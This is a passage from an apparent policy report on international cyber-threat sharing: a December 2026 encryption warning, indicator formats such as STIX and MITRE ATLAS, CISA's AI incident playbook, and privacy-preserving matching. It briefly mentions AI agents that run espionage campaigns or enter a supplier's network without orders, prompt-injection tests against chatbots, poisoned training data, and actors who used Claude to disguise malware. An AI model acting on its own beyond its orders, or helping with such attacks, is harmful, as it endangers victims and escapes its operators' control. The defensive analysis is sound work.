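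The NSA, the US cyber defence agency CISA and the White House cyber office issued the American warning on 2 December and said the AI companies' discoveries posed no immediate, widespread threat. The NSA gave more specific guidance separately for national security systems. Matishak and Martin report that the agency told operators to find and remove several methods outside its approved lists, and suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the warning. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning was "quite rare".

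Allies supported the call but gave few further details. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised "urgent action" but kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. Whitehouse, its technology chief, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid". According to Martin, Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that Australian agencies also joined the call.

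In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not explain how much of the work the models did or whether both companies had found the same weakness.

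| Question | What officials and the two companies had made public by 7 December |
|---|---|
| Is there a weakness? | Yes, in the underlying mathematics |
| Who found it? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| How and when? | While testing AI models "in recent months"; methods and exact dates withheld |
| Which algorithms does it affect? | Withheld, except that NIST's post-quantum standards are not among them |
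| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Withheld |
| What would an attack cost? | Withheld |
| What should owners do? | Move to post-quantum algorithms |

The agencies could have prevented one source of confusion by adding a sentence saying they did not mean Anthropic's theoretical attack. The confusion was serious because that attack concerned lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, and so cast doubt on the algorithms the agencies wanted people to adopt. The extra sentence would have told an attacker little, but readers had to wait a day for Whitehouse's denial, which Anthropic and OpenAI repeated on 5 December.

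#### What outsiders inferred

Within hours of the warning, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had a theory about what the agencies were hiding. The NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, but not for RSA. Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the common 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also reasoned that the attack needed no quantum computer, since the discovery came from AI companies and nobody had announced a major advance in quantum hardware.

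Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified the large curve P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would have expected those choices with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically recommends one algorithm in each broad family, so an algorithm's absence from the list doesn't mean the NSA considers it insecure.

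Probability theory supports Hurst's caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the smaller curves are weak. If the NSA would have written the same list either way, the reader should stay at 10 per cent. If it was four times as likely to write that list when the curves were weak, the reader should move to about 31 per cent. A sender therefore reveals less by keeping to its usual wording than by departing from it. Valsorda notes one departure by the NSA, which explicitly allowed a hybrid of old and new encryption, against its previous recommendations, because the hybrid was the most widely available option. That is good evidence that the NSA was in a hurry, though it doesn't show which algorithm was at risk.

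People with inside knowledge revealed more. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected (posts collected in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) recounts that Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Those guidelines accepted RSA as a stopgap, so an engineer who had acted on his first message might have ruled out an option the NSA allowed. The security expert Bruce Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can fall far short of letting anyone read the traffic. This supports Valsorda's theory, but it is hearsay that neither the agencies nor the companies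 have confirmed.

#### How experts judged advice they could not check

Although Valsorda and Hurst disagreed about the secret, both wanted organisations to move quickly to post-quantum encryption, starting with data that must stay confidential for years, because an eavesdropper can record it now and decrypt it later. Quantum computers were already a reason to do this, so the advice was sound even if the discovery proved minor. When agencies cannot explain a warning, their advice is easiest to justify if recipients ought to follow it anyway.

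Experts found the urgency much harder to judge. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the push because the new algorithms are relatively young. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into what was a strategic priority, not an emergency. Soghoian (2026) collected several of these reactions in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and warned that a rushed change would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. On 3 December, Geller's experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was a fair reading of the public record, but two days later the companies confirmed that they had found real weaknesses.

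None of the agencies offered a cryptographic proof that the finding was real, though it is sometimes possible to do so without revealing the finding. Outsiders could still see how insiders acted. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to migrate their own systems several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems was more than three years later. The companies may have special reasons to hurry, since their models are valuable targets, but a foreign government could reasonably give their schedule more weight than the reassurances.

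The silence did harm beyond confusing engineers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, fell to a two-year low. It is doubtful that naming the algorithms would have calmed anyone, since a confirmed weakness in that curve could have alarmed bitcoin's owners more than the rumour did.

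Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, which is widely mistrusted. The government seems to be moving in the opposite direction. He describes a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Under such rules, fewer people outside government would be free to explain the next warning to foreign defenders.

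## Putting indicators and procedures in abstract form

A carefully worded warning helps human readers, but computers do most of the searching for attacks, checking millions of log entries a day against lists of known signs. To help with this search, a sender has to decide how specific to make its indicators and write them in a form that a machine can compare with those entries.

### From a fingerprint to a technique

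The table lists signs from the invented hospital case, starting with the most specific. The times are rough guesses.

| Sign | Example | How soon the attackers can change it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | The fingerprint of a program the group left on a hospital server | Minutes | Which copy of the file the sender has seen |
| Network address | A server that the program contacts | Hours or days | Which of the group's servers the sender knows about |
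| Tool | Features that every version of the program has | Weeks | How well the sender understands the tool |
| Behaviour | A remote login from an unfamiliar place, then bulk copying of patient records | Months | What defenders look for |
| Technique | Entry through a remote-access program | Years | Very little |

More general signs stay useful longer and reveal less, but they also match more innocent activity. A file's fingerprint matches only that file, whereas a sign such as a remote login also matches hospital staff who log in remotely every day.

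A file's fingerprint is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Nobody can rebuild the file from the string. The string matches only exact copies, so attackers can change the fingerprint by changing a single character of the file, and AI makes such changes easier. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. About 65 per cent of the account holders had used Claude to disguise files or code, for example by producing variants that a scanner would not recognise.

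Specific signs are also the most likely to expose a source. If the group gave each hospital a slightly different file, it could use a published fingerprint to work out which hospital's copy State A had seen. Many groups enter through remote-access programs, so describing that technique alone does not identify any of them. But a general description hides a source only if it fits several groups. If only one group copies patient records in a particular order, a rule describing that order identifies the group as surely as an address would.

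### The cost in false alarms

Suppose a hospital network records 10 million events a day, 10 of which belong to an attack. State A's fingerprint finds one of the 10 and never raises a false alarm. A behavioural rule finds eight, but it also flags 0.01 per cent of the harmless events, or about 1,000 a day. The rule's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is therefore about 0.8 per cent (8 of 1,008). If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, the rule creates about 84 hours of work a day.

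A better rule could help, but its false alarm rate would have to be 125 times lower for half its alarms to be real. Telling recipients where to apply the existing rule is often easier. Suppose the computers running the remote-access program produce 1 per cent of the events, including all 10 malicious ones. If the hospital applies the rule only to those computers, and the false alarm rate stays the same, it gets about 10 false alarms.

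| Method | Attack events found | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 1 of 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Behavioural rule on all computers | 8 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Behavioural rule on computers that run the program | 8 of 10 | 10 | 44% |

One technician could check the 18 alarms in an hour and a half. This requires State A to name the program, but naming it may be safe if many attackers already target it.

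The fingerprint performs worse over a longer period. If the group changes its file every night and attacks at the same rate for 30 days, the fingerprint detects one of the 300 events and the rule detects 240. The fingerprint is still worth sending on the first day, because a hospital that finds a match can act without checking anything else.

### One record in STIX

STIX, the standard format for threat data, has a separate type of record for each kind of information. State A uses STIX here to send the fingerprint of the file that the hospitals could have found themselves. The record also needs routine fields for the STIX version and the pattern language.

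| Field | Invented content | Can the sender omit or generalise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Indicator | No |
| Identifier | A random string | Not omit, but it can use a new one for each audience |
| Created, modified | 1 June 2026, midnight | Not omit, but it can round the times |
| Author | State A's cyber agency | Omit |
| Description | "Program found on hospital servers" | Omit, or write "on servers" |
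| Pattern | The file's fingerprint | Not omit, but it can use a broader pattern |
| Valid from | 1 March 2026 | Not omit, but it can round the date |
| Valid until | 1 September 2026 | Omit |
| Confidence | 80 out of 100 | Omit, or round |
| Release marking | TLP:GREEN | Omit, though recipients then have to guess |

Even routine fields can reveal sensitive information. If the record sent to allies and the vaguer one sent to a wider forum have the same identifier, anyone who obtains both can match them. A confidence score of 100 can suggest that the sender has inside access, since an outside observer is rarely so sure.

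The pattern causes the most difficulty because an indicator is invalid without one. If State A cannot release any fingerprint or address, it can use a behavioural rule as the pattern. It can also send STIX's separate records for techniques and mitigations, which need a name but no pattern. In that case, State C would receive the technique "entry through a remote-access program", linked to the advice to take the program off the public internet.

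TAXII is a set of rules for moving these records between computers. A server keeps the records in collections, and the host decides who may read or add to each one. An exchange could have one collection for close allies and another for every member. Members should normally download a whole collection, because a state that requests only records about one make of power-station controller reveals to the host which equipment it is worried about.

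MISP is a free program that incident response teams use to store and exchange threat data, and it can read and write STIX. A team groups its observations into an "event" and can choose a different audience for each observation. State A could put the fingerprint and the secret network addresses in one event and restrict the addresses to its own agency, though a cautious state would keep them off a shared system. Recipients can also report a "sighting" of an indicator without saying where they saw it, so State A learns that its warning was useful and the victim stays anonymous.

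### Common names for attacks on AI systems

Records about the same technique are easier to compare if everyone uses the same name for it. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains two catalogues of attackers' methods. ATT&CK covers computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers AI systems. The July edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics, or attackers' goals, such as gaining access to a model or stealing data. Each technique has a number, such as AML.T0002 for acquiring public AI artifacts, and AML.T0002.000 narrows this to datasets. Labels show whether a technique concerns predictive, generative or agentic AI. MISP includes the ATLAS techniques as labels, so a team can attach one to an event without writing a description.

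State D, whose vehicle classifier was trained on tampered images, could send its partners only the number assigned to poisoned training data. They would know what kind of attack to look for, but not which supplier or images to check.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as shown to work in research, "Demonstrated" as shown to work in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" as used by an attacker in a real incident. A state could use these grades to warn its partners while disclosing very little. If they believe that a technique is only Demonstrated, but the state knows from a secret source that an attacker has used it, the state can tell them to treat it as Realized. They then learn that the threat is real, but not the date, the victim or the attacker. This is safest for techniques that several groups could plausibly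 use.

#### MITRE's incident-sharing scheme

MITRE has run an exchange for incidents that involve AI systems since September 2024. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) explains that the exchange's reports build on STIX and can describe the affected AI system, its users, the attacker and how the victim detected the attack. Anyone can submit an incident, but according to MITRE only a community of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. The project's 15 partners were mostly large companies and included no governments. Removing names may not protect the affected firms well while incidents are few, because people in an industry often know which firm had trouble that month.

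MITRE also publishes case studies, which defenders can learn from without knowing who the victims were. In one, for seven months, unknown attackers exploited a missing access check in Ray, a program for running AI workloads. They stole sensitive information and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion. Security scans had missed the problem because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. The summary by Colter and colleagues names no victim, but anyone who runs Ray can use it to check their own system.

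A catalogue is only useful for new attacks if its editors keep it current. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with industry helped develop, update or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies in the catalogue. MITRE now releases a new edition every month and has produced its first rapid response report on an emerging incident.

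#### Attackers who use AI

ATLAS mainly describes attacks on AI systems, so it fits State D's case better than the hospital one. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), MITRE's research partnership with industry, planned to extend it to the malicious use of AI in cyber attacks, but much of this material has gone into ATT&CK instead. The April 2026 edition of ATT&CK includes a technique that covers attackers querying public AI services, according to the security blog Hermes Codex. The October edition added more techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

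Technique numbers can still leave out what makes an attack dangerous. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 actions by the holders of the banned accounts, and every action fitted a category in the edition of ATT&CK they used. They also scored each actor's risk from 0 to 100. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored 100, but it had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. The group stood out because its AI agent carried out a chain of steps and made many of the tactical decisions itself, and ATT&CK had no number for that behavior.

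The risk scores come from Anthropic's own method and rely partly on Claude's grading, so they are weak evidence of exactly how dangerous each actor was. The gap in the catalogue exists whether or not the scores are accurate, though the October edition may have closed part of it. Meanwhile, a sender can add the order and pace of the steps to its list of techniques. A defender who reads "four steps in ten minutes, with no pause between them" can see the need to automate the response, though such an exact sequence may also identify the incident. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe Attack Flow, a tool that lets defenders record an incident as a connected sequence.

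### Three partial views of one attack

Someone has to notice that an attack involved AI before anyone can record it. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), the first white paper from its evidence-sharing network INTAiC, explains why no single type of company can see the whole attack.

| Observer | What it sees | What it misses | In the invented hospital case |
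|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, attempts to get round safeguards, automated abuse | Whether the attack succeeded | A customer looking for flaws in the remote-access program |
| Network security firm | Traffic between systems and to attackers' servers | The prompts, and so whether AI was involved | A hospital server contacting an unknown address |
| Endpoint security firm | Files and activity on users' devices | The prompts, and so whether AI was involved | A program copying patient records |

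The model developer can see almost nothing if the group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. According to the white paper, malicious activity is moving towards such models, so the best evidence of AI use may become rarer even as that use grows.

There is also no agreed standard for flagging an incident as AI-related. One firm might flag every attack that begins with a machine-written email, while a firm in another country might wait until a model developer confirms that an agent ran the operation. If their governments then exchange totals, the gap between the two figures may reflect only a difference in how the firms flag incidents.

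Adding two fields to a shared record could reduce this problem. The first would give the role of AI, using the white paper's three categories: assistive use under human direction, agentic use with partial autonomy, and fully autonomous operation. The second would give the basis for the claim, such as a developer's logs or an analyst's inference. Logs are stronger evidence than inference, but citing them is more sensitive because attackers who saw the citation would learn that the developer had found their account.

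Making records abstract also makes it harder to combine the three views. Suppose an AI agent carries out the break-in, and a model developer flags 1,000 suspicious sessions a day, spread evenly through the day. If the hospital reports the minute of the break-in, on average fewer than one unrelated session falls in that minute. If it reports only the day, the developer has 1,000 sessions to examine, and if it reports only the month, about 30,000. The rounding that protects the hospital therefore prevents the developer from matching the break-in to a session, unless the two can compare exact times without revealing them to each other.

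Defenders don't always need to link an attack to AI. A hospital has to contain an intrusion whether or not AI wrote the malware. The white paper suggests that combined evidence is more useful for showing how the threat is changing than for proving that AI played a part in a particular case.

### Procedures that need no incident data

States can also share procedures without mentioning any real attack. A response playbook for hospitals could specify who may cut off remote access, which systems must keep running for patients, and which logs to save before anyone restarts a server. State A could give the playbook to every member of a forum, but it should first remove its staff's names and the exact thresholds that trigger an alarm, since an attacker could use both.

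The timing of a release can also reveal information. If State A publishes a playbook on remote-access programs a week after the break-ins, the hacking group may guess why. An exchange reveals less if it issues procedures on a fixed schedule, on subjects it chose months earlier.

A test protocol lets recipients look for a weakness in their own systems without learning who else had it. Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and code that imitate attacks on AI systems. One of the first scenarios is prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. An organisation can run the test on its own chatbot and keep the result private. If it shares the result, other members learn how common the weakness is, but anyone else who obtains the report learns this too.

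In a joint exercise, officials work through an invented incident. They may find that a point of contact has changed jobs, or that nobody in one country can approve a release at night. The US agency CISA has run two such exercises on AI security incidents with companies, US government bodies and international participants, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. States could base a scenario on a secret incident if they changed enough that a player who knows the real one would not recognise it.

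Procedures are easy to share, and a recipient that has practised them can do more with a short warning. But a hospital cannot find out from procedures alone that someone is attacking it today.

### The US playbook on AI incidents

In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing AI security information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry and other governments. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) includes a reporting checklist with nine headings. CISA accepts incomplete reports, so partners can leave out what they don't know or can't disclose. The right-hand column shows how a state might adapt each heading for a wide international forum.

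| Heading | What CISA asks for, in part | What a state could send |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The kind of event, confidence, whether the source is privileged | The kind of event and confidence |
| Detection | Indicators, times, the way in | Indicators that victims could find, the month |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers exploit or that cause concern | Flaws that have a fix |
| Affected AI system | Model, version, training data, developer | The type of model and its task |
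| Victims | Names or sector, place, harm | Sector, region and severity of harm |
| Wider effects | Effects on operations, suppliers and critical services | Which kinds of supplier should check their systems |
| Mitigations | Steps taken and their status | The same, in general terms |
| Attacker | Identity, techniques, tools | ATT&CK and ATLAS numbers |
| Technical analysis | Prompts and responses, links to earlier attacks | The type of prompt |

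CISA could ask companies some of these questions more easily than one state could ask another. A state that says its information came from a privileged source reveals that the source exists. Sharing an adversarial prompt with the response that shows it worked provides evidence, but it also gives others an attack they can copy.

CISA checks and anonymises the information it receives, and adds context. It may then share the information with companies and international partners, within the limits set by the information's Traffic Light Protocol label.

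The playbook is voluntary. It excludes fairness, ethics and AI safety, by which CISA means risks to human life, health, property or the environment. CISA tells organisations to handle these matters through their own procedures. This boundary is hard to apply when an AI agent enters a foreign supplier's network without orders. The supplier has a security incident, but there may be no attacker to describe, and the agent's owner may consider it a safety problem. States that exchange threat information should decide in advance who receives such reports.

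### The law that protects those who share

The playbook's legal protections come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA. The law shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the federal government or each other. Officials may not use the information for regulatory enforcement, the public cannot obtain it through freedom of information requests, and companies keep their legal privilege and their rights over proprietary material.

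These protections cover information about AI only if it meets the law's definition of a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing wording arguably covers much of what AI requires. But he wants Congress to add definitions for attacks such as distillation. A lawyer might reasonably be unsure whether the current definitions cover distillation, because it doesn't require a break-in.

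The law has depended on short extensions since its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025 and its protections lapsed. Congress renewed them until 30 January 2026 and then until 30 September, and the second renewal did not change the law's substance, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. Another stopgap moved the date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the law again, according to Matishak (2026) in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. The bill would fund the government until 19 March.

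Few people oppose the law itself. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal and that business groups want ten years. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over online speech. Matishak expects the Democrat Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to lead the committee next year.

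Companies can still share when the law lapses, but Mayer Brown (2025) explains that its protections then cover only earlier exchanges. It is unclear how much a lapse matters in practice. Daniel has not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs says in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) that some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse. Neither offers figures, but both could be right, since Daniel's members were already committed to sharing and other companies may have had more cautious lawyers.

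The playbook doesn't expire with the law because it is only guidance. But a company that follows it during a lapse takes a legal risk that it wouldn't take while the law is in force. CISA may also do less with the information it receives, since Daniel says cuts to its staff and funding have led it to issue fewer alerts.

This American dispute matters to foreign governments because some of the warnings CISA passes to them begin as company reports, which could become scarcer during a lapse. A government can partly protect itself by requiring companies in its own territory to report incidents, as the European Union does. That requirement would not cover a model developer's records in California unless the developer was also subject to the government's rules.

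## Comparing records and proving findings without revealing them

Exact records are easy to match, but sharing them reveals a lot. States can try to avoid this with one simple method, exchanging hashes, which are fingerprints that can be made from any data, not just files. In the invented hospital case, State A could send State C hashes of the hacking group's secret network addresses. State C could then hash the addresses in its own logs and look for matches.

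But State C could also hash every possible address. IPv4, the most common kind of network address, allows 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can hash them all in less than five seconds, and State C can then look up every address on State A's list. *Measurement of eDonkey Activity with Distributed Honeypots* (2009) described this kind of "reverse dictionary". The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns that e-mail addresses and phone numbers have the same weakness. Reardon, Egelman and colleagues, in *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies*, bought data from brokers and identified 88 per cent of the hashed records using e-mail addresses from old data breaches.

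Hashes of files are safer because nobody can try every possible file. But anyone who has a file can check whether its hash is on the list, so attackers can check for their own files.

Slower hashes help a little because each guess takes longer. *Private Sharing of IOCs and Sightings* (van de Kamp, Peter and colleagues, 2016) proposed hiding the details of an indicator cryptographically, and a programmer later used that idea to build a module for MISP, the threat-sharing program. According to the module's description, *A privacy-aware exchange module to securely and privately share your indicators*, an attacker can still find the hidden data by guessing. If each guess took a tenth of a second, one processor would need almost 14 years to try every IPv4 address, but a thousand processors could do it in five days. Honest recipients would also have to wait, since checking a million addresses from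 their own logs would take one processor about 28 hours.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties learn which entries their lists share and nothing about the rest. Each side disguises its entries with a secret number, so the other side cannot identify them by disguising likely entries itself and looking for matches. The earliest version used the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a way for two computers to agree on a secret over an open line, according to *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025). In a toy example, the states do all their arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

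1. The states agree on a rule that turns each address into a number. State A's two addresses become 8 and 5, and State C's become 8 and 7.
2. State A chooses the secret exponent 3 and State C chooses 5. State A sends 8<sup>3</sup> and 5<sup>3</sup>, which are 6 and 10 modulo 23. State C sends 8<sup>5</sup> and 7<sup>5</sup>, which are 16 and 17.
3. Each state raises the numbers it received to its own exponent and returns the results in the same order.
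4. Both states look for numbers that appear in both sets of results.

| Holder | Address as a number | After the holder's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| State A | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| State C | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| State C | 7 | 17 | 14 |

The shared address becomes 2 in either order because (8<sup>3</sup>)<sup>5</sup> and (8<sup>5</sup>)<sup>3</sup> are both 8<sup>15</sup>. State A cannot test guesses about State C's other address without State C's exponent. With numbers this small, it could find the exponent by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or elliptic curves, so that today's computers cannot recover the exponent. A large quantum computer could, and both that risk and the encryption warning of December 2026 are reasons to choose a version that uses newer mathematics.

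Private set intersection doesn't check that the lists are genuine. A dishonest participant could enter every possible address, as *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* points out. Limiting the length of lists makes this harder. If each list can have at most 10,000 entries, a participant needs about 430,000 runs to cover all IPv4 addresses. But the limit helps little when there are few possible entries. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a participant could learn the times of another state's incidents that month in five runs.

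True entries can also be harmful. If the government behind the hacking group joined the exchange, it could enter the addresses of the group's own servers, and each match would identify a server that State A had discovered. If the states used a variant that gives only the number of matches, the group would still learn that State A had found some of its servers, but not which ones to replace.

The hospital and the AI model developer could use the method to compare the exact times of suspicious events. One match would prove little. If the developer has 1,000 suspicious sessions spread randomly over the day's 1,440 minutes, about half of those minutes contain a session, so an unrelated event has about a 50 per cent chance of matching by accident. If the hospital enters ten events from ten different minutes, the chance that all ten match by accident is about one in a thousand. The method finds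 only exact matches, so the two clocks have to agree. If the hospital allows for an error of one minute either way, the chance of ten accidental matches rises to about 26 per cent.

### A test on Canadian network logs

CANARIE, which connects more than 700 Canadian research and educational institutions to the internet, looks for outside addresses that contact several institutions within a short time. In earlier research, this method detected 95 per cent of attacks on multiple institutions. The 106 institutions in CANARIE's detection programme send it their logs unencrypted, so it receives far more information than it needs.

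*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a method that identifies an address only if at least three institutions have recorded it. The method relies on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. For each address in its logs, an institution calculates one point on a parabola. The parabola's shape depends on the address and on a key that the institutions keep from CANARIE, but every parabola passes through the origin. CANARIE tests sets of three points, each from a different institution. If the parabola through the three points passes through the origin, they almost certainly come from the same address, and CANARIE tells the three institutions which of their points matched.

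The researchers tested the method on a week of logs from 54 institutions, recorded in November 2023 at about 8 billion entries a day. They ran it separately for each hour. On average, 33 institutions took part in a run and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. Matching the points took 170 seconds on average and 438 seconds at most, not including the time to calculate them. The best earlier method would have taken days. The researchers used a single server with 80 processor cores, so the test shows that the calculation is feasible but not how well it would work across separate networks.

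The method would be slower in a large forum of states because the work grows with the number of possible groups of three. There are 5,456 such groups among 33 participants and about 1.18 million among the 193 members of the United Nations. At the same speed, matching one hour of logs from all 193 members would take about ten hours. If each state entered 10,000 suspicious addresses instead of its full logs, matching would take about 43 minutes.

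States would also have to decide how far to trust the host. In the simpler version, each participant sends a single message, but a host that got the key from one participant could test every possible address. Arpaci and colleagues' second version prevents this by dividing the secret among several key holders, at least one of whom must not collude with the host. It takes five rounds of messages, and calculating the points takes about ten times as long.

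### Adding up numbers without revealing them

States sometimes need only a total, such as the number of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals in a region. They can calculate it through secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A common technique is secret sharing. For example, States A, B and C might have recorded 12, 7 and 30 incidents. Each state splits its count into three pieces that add up to the count modulo 100, choosing the first two at random. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other states.

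| Count | Piece for State A | Piece for State B | Piece for State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A: 12 | 45 | 81 | 86 |
| State B: 7 | 60 | 22 | 25 |
| State C: 30 | 17 | 50 | 63 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 22 | 53 | 74 |

Each state adds up the pieces it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to 149, or 49 modulo 100, which is the correct total. State A has seen only one piece of State C's count, the 17, which would look just as random if the count were 3 or 90.

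But if States A and B work together, they can subtract their own counts from the total of 49 and find that State C had 30 incidents. Better cryptography cannot prevent this, because they need only the total and their own counts.

#### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one contributor by adding random noise to the total. The noise ensures that removing or changing a given piece of information alters the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. When ε is 0.5, the limit is about 1.65.

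The amount of noise depends on what the states want to hide. To hide whether any single incident happened, a standard method (Laplace noise) adds an average error of 1/ε, or 2 incidents. States A and B would still know that State C had roughly 30. To hide a state's whole count, which might be anything from 0 to 50, the average error has to be 50/ε, or 100, which is too large for a total of 49 to be useful. With a hundred states and a total of about 1,600, the same error is roughly 6 per cent, small enough to show a large trend.

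States also have to generate the noise jointly, because a state that knew the noise could subtract it. They should not repeat the same calculation with fresh noise, because anyone could average the results. Averaging a hundred results would reduce the typical error to about a tenth of the error in a single result.

#### Trials on cyber losses and sightings

*SCRAM*, by Vaikuntanathan, Weitzner and Zhang (2020), describes a platform that researchers at MIT built for pooling data on cyber losses. Six large companies took part in the pilot. One computation measured how widely they had adopted 171 security measures, and another linked the losses from 49 incidents to the measures that had failed. The most costly failures involved malware, traffic through unauthorised ports and the handling of security logs. Each type cost the companies more than $1 million in total, according to *Helping companies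 prioritize their cybersecurity investments* by Conner-Simons (2020).

The companies got useful results without showing each other their losses, but the pilot was small. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, the researchers acknowledged that a larger sample would make a single incident's cost less likely to leak through the results. They also said many companies had wanted to see the first results before contributing. States may hesitate for the same reason, so a host would probably need to start with a few willing members, even though members have the least privacy in a small group.

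MISP's *SACTI* (2022) describes a later program, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that adds up how often each participant has seen an indicator. To deal with small groups, the program publishes the total only if enough participants report at least one sighting. Without this minimum, the total could reveal a company's figure when everybody knows the attack hit that company. TNO simulated the whole group on one machine and considered the running time realistic for 100 participants and 10,000 indicators, but did not manage a proper simulation with hundreds of participants.

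SACTI cannot detect when a participant reports a false number, but it caps each report at 127 sightings, so one false report can change a total by at most 127. States could use similar caps, although a cap low enough to limit the effect of false reports may also prevent a state under heavy attack from reporting its true figure.

Researchers have also used secure computation for calculations more complicated than addition. Two satellite operators, for example, can estimate the risk of a collision without showing each other their exact orbits. Both operators want an accurate answer, but a state in a threat exchange may gain from a wrong one, which makes threat data harder to work with in that respect.

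### Committing to a finding before disclosing it

A state that may want to prove later that it knew about a threat today can publish a commitment, usually a hash of a document it keeps secret. When it releases the document, anyone can hash it and confirm that the text hasn't changed. If the document is short or easy to guess, the state should add a long random string before hashing it. Otherwise a reader could test guesses such as "the flaw is in program X", as State C did with network addresses.

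Anthropic uses commitments for software flaws that its AI models find. When it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish the details. By 2 November 2026, its public ledger had 7,349 commitments. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and 629 of those flaws had a fix.

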